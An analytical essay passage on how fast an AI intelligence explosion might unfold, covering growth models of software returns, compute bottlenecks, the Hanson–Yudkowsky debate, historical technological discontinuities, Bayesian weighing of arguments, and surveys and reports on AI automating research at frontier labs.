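Here *k* is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β, the difficulty exponent, measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If software has been improving at a steady rate, then *E*^λ must have risen as fast as *S*^β. Each doubling of effort therefore came with λ/β doublings of efficiency. The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter, *r*, which researchers can estimate from the record of human research.

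Once AI systems do all the research, effort is proportional to software efficiency, so *S* can replace *E* in the formula. The growth rate is then proportional to *S* raised to the power λ − β. It rises over time if λ is greater than β (that is, if *r* is above 1) and falls if *r* is below 1.

The table shows how long ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first doubling took six months and β were 1.

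| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 449 months |
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 182 months |
| 1 | Same length | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 35 months |
| 2 | 50% shorter | 12 months |

These times depend on more than *r*. Forethought sets λ at 1 and lets β vary, which doesn't change the threshold but makes ten doublings take 38 months at *r* = 1.2 and 321 months at *r* = 0.7. The times also depend on the starting speed. Forethought estimates that AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, and guesses that full automation would immediately cut the doubling time to a month or two. If it fell to one month, efficiency would improve roughly 30-fold in the first year even at *r* = 0.7, where progress slows over time.

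### Whether a gentle takeoff needs fine-tuning

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that an AI improving itself should either stall or explode. For it to improve at a pace people could follow, returns would have to diminish in exactly the right way, and he thought that unlikely. A reader replied that if the process is too complicated to predict, the right conclusion is "I don't know". Yudkowsky answered by comparing the problem to predicting the path of the asteroid Apophis. Even if astronomers can't predict its exact path, they can estimate the size of the small region it would have to pass through to hit Earth. He thinks the range of speeds that people could follow is similarly small, just as temperatures that people can live in are rare in the universe.

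The growth model gives the width of this target. If a gentle takeoff is one in which the thousandfold improvement takes between one and 20 years, and the first doubling takes six months, then *r* has to lie between about 0.64 and 2. Forethought's best guess for *r* on fixed hardware is between about 0.5 and 2, so the supposedly tiny target covers most of the plausible range. If the first doubling takes one month, the target is still wide, but it moves to between about 0.27 and 0.94, which excludes any *r* above 1.

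Yudkowsky's argument would be reasonable if we knew nothing about the rate, but AI research already runs on human timescales, and AI systems are taking it over piece by piece, so the process starts on those timescales. He is right about the long run, in that growth stays at a constant rate only if *r* is exactly 1. In the model, if *r* = 1.2, every doubling after the tenth happens within the following 12 months. Physical limits would have to take effect at some point, but nobody knows whether that would be after ten doublings or thirty.

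People could also keep growth steady on purpose. Forethought compares this to the COVID pandemic, when governments imposed restrictions as infections rose and lifted them as infections fell. If governments tightened rules on AI research whenever it seemed too fast and relaxed them whenever it seemed too slow, growth could stay close to constant even if the returns to research wouldn't keep it steady by themselves.

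### Computing power as the rate-limiter

Byrnes puts the burden of proof on those who expect a slower takeoff. He asks them to name the bottleneck that would hold things up for years once a working method exists and training takes weeks. This is a fair challenge about the kind of AI he has in mind, which needs few chips. It isn't decisive even there, since large projects often run late for reasons that nobody identified at the start. But opponents who can't name the cause of a delay can't say much about how long it would last.

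For AI research as companies do it today, the obvious candidate is computing power for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines this objection with a formula that economists use for production with two inputs:

speed of progress = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*K* is computing power, *L* is research labour and both start at 1. The halves give the two inputs equal shares. The substitution parameter, ρ, measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero and the speed approaches (½)^(1/ρ). With ρ = −0.4, this limit is about 5.7, so an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would make progress less than six times as fast.

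| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

The value of −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing. Researchers at Epoch AI used it to argue that an explosion driven by software alone would soon end. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Everything in the table depends on whether these estimates apply to AI research.

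Davidson gives several reasons to doubt it. In the studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changed by a factor of about two, but automation might change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also measured the effect of hiring more factory workers, whereas AIs doing research would become faster and cleverer as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would go six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If that guess is right, raising everyone to the best human standard would speed up progress slightly more than the formula allows for unlimited superhuman labour at ρ = −0.4. The survey is weak evidence because it had only eight respondents, and the estimate of ρ is also weak evidence because it comes from manufacturing.

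Another reason, from the economist Chad Jones, is that ρ looks closer to zero over decades than over a few years. Extra workers at first crowd around the same machines and achieve little, but firms eventually invent ways of working that suit the workers and machines they have. Davidson suggests that AI researchers who think very quickly might reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could design experiments better, stop them as soon as the answer is clear and concentrate on methods that need few chips.

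Davidson's best argument is that better software reduces the compute researchers need for each experiment. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability, so the number of experiments can grow even when the hardware is fixed. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are really informative, and that greater efficiency doesn't allow more of those, because the largest models keep getting larger. Davidson answers that the number of experiments of that size the world could run had fallen considerably over the previous ten years, while algorithms kept improving at least as fast as before.

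He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and says that values in this range make little difference until labour has grown by a factor of about 100,000. But in the table, 1,000 times the labour makes progress 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 and only 10 times as fast at −0.2. He bases this range partly on his own sense that a maximum speed-up below 10 would be implausibly low, which is close to assuming the answer. He calls the piece a rough research note and gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective computing power 100,000-fold in under a year.

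### How far the estimates agree

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how quickly a kind of software improved with how quickly the effort behind it grew. For image recognition, Epoch AI estimated 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under fixed constraints), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

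Forethought raises these figures to a range of about 1 to 4 because they measure only the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance, leaving out new abilities and improvements made after training. It then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 because all the recorded software progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, and returns would probably be worse on fixed hardware. Both adjustments are informed guesses, and both are larger than the gap between most of the original estimates and 1.

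Ho and Whitfill made newer estimates for language models. When they measured effort by the number of published papers, *r* came out above 1. They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and its spending on computing, with a weight of one third for staff and two thirds for computing. Between 2022 and 2025, this measure grew at a continuous rate of about 1.15 a year (0.85 for staff and 1.3 for computing). Training efficiency grew at about 1.1, which means it roughly tripled each year. The ratio of the two rates puts *r* at about 0.96.

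They then hold computing power fixed. If computing contributes two thirds of research effort, growth in AI labour can supply only the remaining third, so they divide *r* by three. All their estimates then fall below 1, which means the explosion dies out. This result is much more pessimistic than Forethought's, mostly because it assumes that better software doesn't increase the supply of useful experiments. Davidson expects better software to let the same chips run proportionally more experiments that are just as useful. If so, the supply of experiments grows along with the labour, and there is no reason to divide by three. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

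Greenblatt gives a roughly 50% chance that software progress alone could produce an explosion, by which he means a gain equal to about five extra years of progress in algorithms. He guessed that researchers with a tenth of their present computing power would work about 2.5 times more slowly, which gives computing a weight of 0.4. A reader found a mistake in his calculation and reworked it with the same inputs, getting 0.9 for the equivalent of *r* on fixed hardware, or 0.99 if algorithms improve fourfold a year instead of three and a half times. Greenblatt accepted the correction but also came to think that each improvement in algorithms might raise the output of AI labour by about twice as many doublings as he had assumed, which would double the result to about 1.8. That single revision moves the result across the threshold of 1, which is consistent with a probability of 50%.

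The data on research effort are poor. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models borrowed important ideas from research on images, so a count of papers about language misses some of the effort. A count of one company's staff leaves out universities. The formula also allows any amount of research to happen at once, even though some discoveries depend on earlier ones. And it treats a smarter AI as equivalent to a larger number of AIs, even though a huge number of copies of a weak model like GPT-2 would achieve very little.

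They recommend experiments, such as giving researchers at a company randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. Other experiments could test how often methods that work in small models also work in large ones. Experiments on the largest models are expensive, so few organisations besides the leading companies could run them.

### Signs to watch for

A post from January 2026, *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, lists observations that would help before anyone runs such experiments. The most telling would be progress that continued to accelerate after the supply of chips stopped growing quickly, since the extra speed would have to come from labour. Important discoveries by universities with only a few chips, or continued success by companies with less computing power than their competitors, would suggest that computing power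 isn't much of a bottleneck. The post predicts fairly decisive evidence by 2030.

A commenter doubts that any of this would be informative, because an explosion might depend on some ability that AI systems can increase and people can't, such as inventing good theories from very little data. In that case, we couldn't learn from the record of human research what happens when that ability starts to grow, much as no one could have learned from the years before 2019 how fast COVID would spread. Even if one generation of AI didn't set off an explosion, the next might.

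The author replies that early AI researchers will work much like a large human staff, with people still managing them, so human returns are a reasonable guide to the first stage. That seems right, and a takeoff has to get through its first stage. The commenter's view that some level of ability could set off an explosion is possible, but it is another existence argument, and no finite number of failures can refute it. It should still become less probable with each AI generation that fails to do so, as the commenter accepts.

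AI systems already do enough research to provide some of the evidence directly. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimates, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) adds that AI collaborated on more than 90% of the research.

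Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI help with the remaining work should raise this figure, and the time people spend checking the results should lower it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, a June report on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, human review of code had become a constraint at the company. Anthropic had sped up coding until another step was the slow one, as Amdahl's law would lead one to expect.

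The same report contains evidence about judgement, which matters more than coding once AI systems write nearly all the code. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of what to do next with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude did as well as the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If AI systems come to choose experiments better than people do, each hour of computing time will produce more. Davidson's reply to the bottleneck objection depends on this effect.

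In August 2026, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. In November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an independent finding that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The second figure doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from AI, because a company can double its pace in a year partly by buying chips and hiring people.

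The independent finding came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low. But in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't yet use it to separate the effect of AI labour from that of more chips.

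## How much weight qualitative arguments deserve and whether they persuade

Anthropic has kept the most informative measurements of its acceleration private, and public estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, so forecasters of takeoff speed still have to rely partly on qualitative arguments. How much weight these arguments deserve is a separate question from whether they have persuaded anyone, since people can accept bad arguments or reject good ones.

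### Hanson's preference for tested ideas

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in 2008, on a blog they then shared. MIRI later published their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). According to Hanson's summary, they agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that long-term trends are only suggestive evidence about the future. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

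Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that most tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

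Yudkowsky found it flabbergasting that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse to a self-improving AI. The mouse made Engelbart's team somewhat more productive but didn't change their brains. Hanson's question about investors is still a good one, because answering it requires evidence that would distinguish a real UberTool from the many groups that merely sound like one.

Hanson based his own forecast on the history of growth. He counted four occasions when a much faster kind of growth began, with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. He reasoned that if the next transition resembles these, it will take a few years at most, and the economy will then double every week to month. Most people would consider that extremely fast, and Hanson's doubts were mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone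 else.

An outside view forecast is based on the record of similar past cases, while an inside view forecast is based on a causal account of the case at hand. Yudkowsky describes the experiments that made the outside view respectable. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining this year's trips. Imagining the trips in more detail makes them more optimistic and less accurate.

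Hanson rejected the charge that he was drawing superficial analogies. He gave the example of a hammer, whose length and head mass matter for how hard it hits, and whose texture and colour matter for how it would look on a wall. Neither description is deeper than the other, and people learn which to use by finding out what has worked. Thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the concepts of growth economics on real cases, whereas Yudkowsky relied on his own concept of "optimization", which few other analysts had adopted. Hanson wrote that, for subjects we know little about, "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Vet Abstractions*, he called the use of untested abstractions his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

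A reviewer of the published debate, writing in 2013 on the economics site Econlib, argued that observation is a better guide to the world than imagination and expressed surprise that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. That standard is too strict, since it would have ruled out every forecast of a technology not yet built.

### Yudkowsky's objection to trends

Yudkowsky's reply draws on the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. For years, economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, but during those years the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When it stopped doing so to reduce unemployment further, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the old relationship shifted. Lucas concluded in 1976 that to predict the effects of a new policy, economists should model what the policy leaves unchanged,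 such as people's preferences and the available technology.

Yudkowsky makes a qualitative argument about Moore's law. Human engineers produced that trend, and their brains ran at the same speed throughout. He once asked Ray Kurzweil why his chart continued along the same line past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought superintelligent engineers should progress faster than the trend. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every 18 months of engineers' thinking, and that the engineers run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, so speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe the 36-month figure, but he does believe that progress would speed up. He says he would be indignant if engineers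 who thought a million times faster made slower progress than people do.

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky sorted forecasting problems by how well people understand their parts. Engineers could calculate the path of the first Moon rocket before launch because they understood every part of the problem. For a software project that resembles earlier ones, the outside view works better. For something new, where the causes have changed, he thinks both calculation and the outside view fail, and people should use a "weak inside view". This means picturing the causes and drawing only loose conclusions, and only when the considerations mostly point one way. With this method, he could say that progress should speed up at some point, but not that its doubling time should halve.

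Yudkowsky also complains of "reference class tennis", in which each person picks a different set of past cases. Kurzweil compares advanced AI to Moore's law, and Hanson compares it to farming and industry. Someone in an online discussion compared it to beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have "a 0% success rate". All of them could say they were taking the outside view. Yudkowsky argues that two people who propose different causal models can at least examine the causes and look for evidence about them.

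For this reason Yudkowsky wants each side to write down a model of growth and say which historical observations would refute it. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion to fizzle might propose that improvements to chips get harder very quickly. That model is wrong if it implies that human engineers could never have kept up Moore's law for decades. A model in which only the number of minds matters has a similar problem if it implies that ten chimpanzees could replace a human researcher. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave a lot of room for error.

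He is right about Moore's law, because nobody should expect a trend produced by human engineers to keep its pace after something much faster replaces them. But his method shows only that progress would speed up, not by how much, and "faster than now" is compatible with a takeoff that lasts thirty years. Hanson supplies a rate, but four past transitions can't support an estimate as precise as a doubling every week to month. Hanson himself put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

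Neither method predicted the kind of AI that came next. Hanson thought emulations, software copies of scanned human brains, would probably arrive before hand-coded AI, and Yudkowsky thought the reverse. Developers instead trained large networks on text, an approach that fits neither description well.

### Sudden jumps in past technologies

In 2008 Yudkowsky wondered whether trends or causal reasoning had done better when the two disagreed, but he couldn't easily think of a historical case. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) contains several. It looked for sudden departures from 38 trends in the history of technology, and measured each jump by how many years earlier a quantity reached its new level than the previous trend implied. For example, a quantity at 600 that had been growing by 2 a year would take 100 years to reach 800. If it reached 800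 in five years, the jump was 95 years.

The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend. Ten events produced jumps that were both. Some of them were:

| Event | What changed | Size of jump in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure went from about 13 to 62.5 metres | Over 1,000 |
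| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Short messages took hours instead of over a week | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner's | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight rose from about 2 to 4,500 times TNT's | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Moscow to New York fell from 14 hours to 24 minutes | About 500 |
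| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor went from about 30 to over 90 kelvin | 140 |

The 1919 flight is the kind of case Yudkowsky was looking for. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace of AI Impacts explains that aeroplanes had been getting steadily faster, but could not cross the Atlantic without stopping until their range reached about 1,600 miles. By then they were far faster than ships. Someone could have predicted the jump by following the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not by extending the record of Atlantic crossings. The same is true of the missile, which coasts for most of its flight and so must travel at thousands of miles an hour to get across at all.

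Causal reasoning did badly on superconductors, which are materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough. Physicists thought their Nobel Prize-winning theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. Extending the trend would not have predicted the 1987 discovery of superconductivity above that limit either, but the theory gave people a reason to be confident that it wouldn't happen. Looking at causes helped most where engineers could measure them, as with the speed and range of aeroplanes. Nobody has a comparable measurement for an undiscovered AI architecture.

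The collection is less useful for estimating how often jumps happen, because the researchers chose trends that they thought might contain them. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained a large and robust jump, but the researchers treat such figures as a loose upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities* considered 50 technologies, found big jumps in 12, and guessed that about four, or 8%, would meet AI Impacts' standard. The author suspects that even 8% is too high.

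The answer also depends on whether one counts jumps per year or per new data point. The trends averaged 0.001 large, robust jumps a year each, which gives about a 1% chance of one per decade. In the same data, such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points. If an AI benchmark gets a new record every quarter, that gives a 43% chance that at least one of the 40 records in a decade is such a jump. This is surely too high, because frequent records tend to be small steps. The size of a jump also depends on the curve used to measure it. The SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that was already accelerating towards infinity.

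AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years' worth of progress in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none for AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that made deep learning popular, although it had only two earlier years of competition results for comparison. But measuring jumps in years makes them hard to find in a field that moves quickly. On METR's original estimate, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months. If a model went overnight from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take a working year, it would change the world, but AI Impacts would not count that as a jump because the model would be only about six years ahead of schedule.

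According to *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, the main dispute is whether new AI systems will improve along much steeper curves than existing ones. Some past technologies did start improving much faster. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the annual increase in the land speed record rose from 1.8 mph to 164 mph. After a flight in 1956, the annual increase in the aircraft speed record rose from 16 mph to 129 mph. Neither change involved a jump of 100 years of progress. So a technology can begin to improve many times faster without first making a large jump, and counting jumps would not reveal the change.

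This record gives anyone who thought technologies never jump a reason to take a sudden takeoff more seriously, but it doesn't support the idea that jumps are normal. None of the ten events involved a technology that went on to design its own successors, which is the feature that makes Yudkowsky doubt the comparison.

### A rule for weighing an argument

An argument deserves weight in proportion to how much likelier it would be to look sound if its conclusion were true than if its conclusion were false. This follows from the ordinary rule for updating probabilities, in which the odds of a claim are multiplied by the ratio of those two chances. Suppose someone starts by giving a fast takeoff a 10% probability and then hears an argument for it that looks sound:

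| Chance of looking sound if takeoff will be fast | Chance of looking sound if it won't | Ratio | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 90% | 9% | 10 | 53% |

The second column matters most, and people tend to forget it. Clever people can make a plausible case for many false conclusions, especially when nobody can check the steps. One way to estimate the number in that column is to try to build an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion from the same materials. This is easy with reference classes, as Kurzweil, Hanson and the sceptic in the online discussion showed. A comparison with a single hand-picked set of past cases should therefore usually change a reader's view very little.

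The human brain would be just as impressive whether takeoff lasted a week or thirty years. For someone who already accepts that fast-growing designs exist, an argument from the brain therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence about speed. Yudkowsky's argument about faster engineers is much stronger evidence about speed, because it is hard to argue credibly that engineers who think a million times faster would make slower progress. But it concludes only that progress will speed up. It would look equally sound whether takeoff lasted a week or a decade, so it isn't evidence for the shorter time.

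The rule also explains what is valuable in both sides' demands. Hanson wants concepts that have predicted many past cases correctly, and such concepts are less likely to look sound by accident. Yudkowsky wants models that could have conflicted with history but didn't, and the same is true of them. Thorstad's demand for positive reasons to expect sustained growth also fits the rule, because people often find no obstacle whether or not one exists.

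Arguments that share a premise shouldn't each get full weight. If two arguments each have a likelihood ratio of 3 and are independent, together they multiply the odds by 9. But if both depend on the claim that a small change to a chimpanzee's brain produced ours, a single mistake could make both look sound, so the second adds little.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) questioned each other's assumptions in a long written exchange. Christiano had argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance because it treats smooth progress as the default and asks others to disprove it. He objected that an earlier system can have 95% of the technology and far less than 10% of the effect. He argued that no cryptocurrency paper had all but one of Bitcoin's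 ideas and led to a tenth as many transactions a year earlier, and that chimpanzees don't build spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

These examples refute the claim that a slightly worse system always has nearly as much effect as a better one. They are weaker evidence about what usually happens, because Yudkowsky picked them to make his point and because the winner takes most of the business in currencies and online shopping. AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps and still found no large, robust one in about two thirds of its trends. That makes smooth progress a reasonable starting assumption.

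Yudkowsky also said that after any fast takeoff, people will be able to find earlier systems that foreshadowed it. This is probably true, so the steady improvement of AI so far is not strong evidence against him. But he can't count that improvement as a success for his view either, because his view fits nearly any history up to just before takeoff.

### What a debate audience and AI researchers concluded

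In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky defended the claim that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers in farming or industry did. According to Hanson's account, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), the audience voted 45 to 40 for Yudkowsky before the debate and 33 to 32 for Hanson afterwards.

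Hanson warned against reading much into this victory, writing that people who defend contrarian positions usually "win" such debates. In an earlier debate with economist Bryan Caplan, he started 42 to 10 behind and finished 25 to 20 behind, which also counted as a win. A post on Econlib explains that someone who defends a view nobody holds at the start cannot lose under this scoring. That problem is smaller for the 2011 debate, because the audience was almost evenly split.

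A bigger difficulty is that 20 of the 85 votes disappeared, 13 from Yudkowsky's side and 7 from Hanson's. A commenter who had heard the recording said the missing voters had become undecided. If so, the debate mainly made people less sure, but without individual ballots nobody can tell whether anyone changed sides. The motion was also mostly about who would gain power and only partly about speed.

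Surveys of AI researchers address takeoff more directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those invited, collected in the autumn of 2023. Some of them read a short version of the intelligence explosion argument, in which a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years once AI systems do nearly all research and development. They then rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct, a question researchers had also answered in 2016 and 2022.

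| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive progress within 2 years of human-level AI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Year by which human-level AI has an even chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

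(The last row is a combined forecast. "Human-level" here means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people can.)

The first four rows measure views on takeoff, and the typical researcher's answer hardly changed in seven years. During that time Christiano published his case for a slow takeoff, AI Impacts published its record of jumps, and Yudkowsky and Christiano had their exchange. The survey could easily have missed a small shift, because only 232, 386 and 299 people rated the argument in the three survey years and the middle answer covers nearly 20 percentage points. Shifts in opposite directions could also have cancelled out. Many of these researchers may never have read the longer arguments, so the survey is a poor test of whether those arguments persuade people who do.

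The researchers weren't especially good forecasters either. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the year by which respondents gave AI an even chance of success moved from 2047 to 2116. Respondents also expected AI to need 27 years, until around 2050, to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem. Alpöge found a computer-checked proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude only three years after the survey.

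### Why disagreements about AI risk last

Two further studies concern views of AI risk, which depend only partly on takeoff speed. In *Why They Disagree* (December 2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said between 2018 and March 2026 about the dangers of AI. They used several language models to break each guest's reasoning into premises and find those on which optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked.

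Of the basic disagreements about the risk of human extinction, 40% were about what causes what, 26% about what will happen, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. Takeoff appears in one example, a comparison of the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. One of their basic disagreements is whether AI will become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and settling it would resolve four of their other disagreements. At least for this pair, takeoff speed accounts for much of the difference in their views of risk.

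The study doesn't measure persuasion, since it compares what people said on a podcast and doesn't follow them over time. The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to testing it by running an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. According to Koçak and colleagues, months of structured discussion among small groups of experts produced little convergence, and the experts again differed mainly in their causal models and forecasts rather than their morals.

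This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to settle the matter by argument, because the participants had far more time and help than someone reading an essay. It doesn't show that the arguments are bad, since experts may have heard most of them already and accounted for them in their initial forecasts. The forecasts were also about the probability of catastrophe, so two participants could have come to agree about takeoff and still disagreed about whether people would keep control of the resulting AI.

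### Accounts from people who were not persuaded

Byrnes does not expect his case for a fast takeoff from brain-like AI to persuade sceptics. That is realistic, because the essay gives readers who don't share his judgements about neuroscience little reason to adopt them.

The case for slow takeoff has also failed to persuade some people. In 2019 someone asked online why nobody had answered Christiano and AI Impacts, and whether the debate was "decided". In *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* (2019), Lukas Gloor gave some reasons for remaining unconvinced. One is that small differences in the ability to learn add up. A child slightly more curious than a classmate might score 100% on a test when the classmate scores 95%, but be far ahead by the end of university because they chose better books and understood them more deeply.

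Gloor then imagines many copies of one person spending a thousand years reading the entire internet. Copies of Gloor at 12 would probably produce nothing of value. Copies at 19 probably wouldn't either, but they might produce something extremely useful if they planned, divided the work and noticed their own mistakes. Gloor finds it plausible that this ability appears fairly suddenly, and that an AI slightly above the threshold could get much more out of the internet than one slightly below it.

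Gloor's last point doesn't depend on a threshold. Companies release new models no more often than every few months, so even smooth progress would look like a series of jumps if it were fast enough. A project two months ahead of its rivals might then have a decisive lead.

The last point is the strongest, because it shows that evidence for smooth progress is not evidence for slow progress. The story about the copies is an untested intuition. Gloor says as much, and asks readers who find the sketch unconvincing not to lower their estimate of the probability of a fast takeoff much because of it. That request is fair by the rule above, because an informal sketch by someone who had not discussed it with anyone would probably have gaps whether or not a fast takeoff is likely.

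The original question also shows that silence is hard to interpret. It listed several possible reasons for the lack of a reply, including that nobody had time and that the subject was too hard to explain. Yudkowsky replied in detail two years later, so readers who had taken the silence as a concession were wrong.

### Arguments or observed progress

The clearest change of view in this evidence is about dates. The researchers' forecast for human-level AI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters about AI safety came out during that second period. The new models are the likelier cause, since they were direct evidence of what AI could do, but we can't tell from Grace and colleagues' figures why people changed their answers.

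The same new models did not change the median answers about an intelligence explosion. This makes sense if researchers took the models as evidence that human-level AI was closer, but not as evidence of what would happen after it arrived. Those answers date from 2023, when AI systems did almost none of the work of AI research. Researchers who have since watched AI systems take over much of that work have more direct evidence about takeoff.

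Some people have changed their estimates because of an argument. Greenblatt, for example, revised his estimate of the returns to software research after a reader found a mistake in it. His argument was quantitative, so the reader could point to the exact step that was wrong. Nobody can find such a step in a disagreement over whether AI is more like farming or the first living cell.

For most recent changes of view, we can't tell from the evidence whether arguments or observed progress caused them. Company leaders who want to slow AI development now point to how much of their code AI writes. That is observed progress, but they may consider it important because Good and others had argued that AI systems would one day improve AI. An argument that persuades no one when it first appears can still determine how people interpret later evidence.

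A survey could separate the effect of arguments on forecasts from the effect of measured AI progress by following the same researchers over time. Each year, it would show a random half of the researchers the arguments about takeoff and the other half only the latest measurements of AI progress, then compare how the two groups' forecasts changed. The surveys since 2016 did not do this, and neither did the vote at Jane Street.
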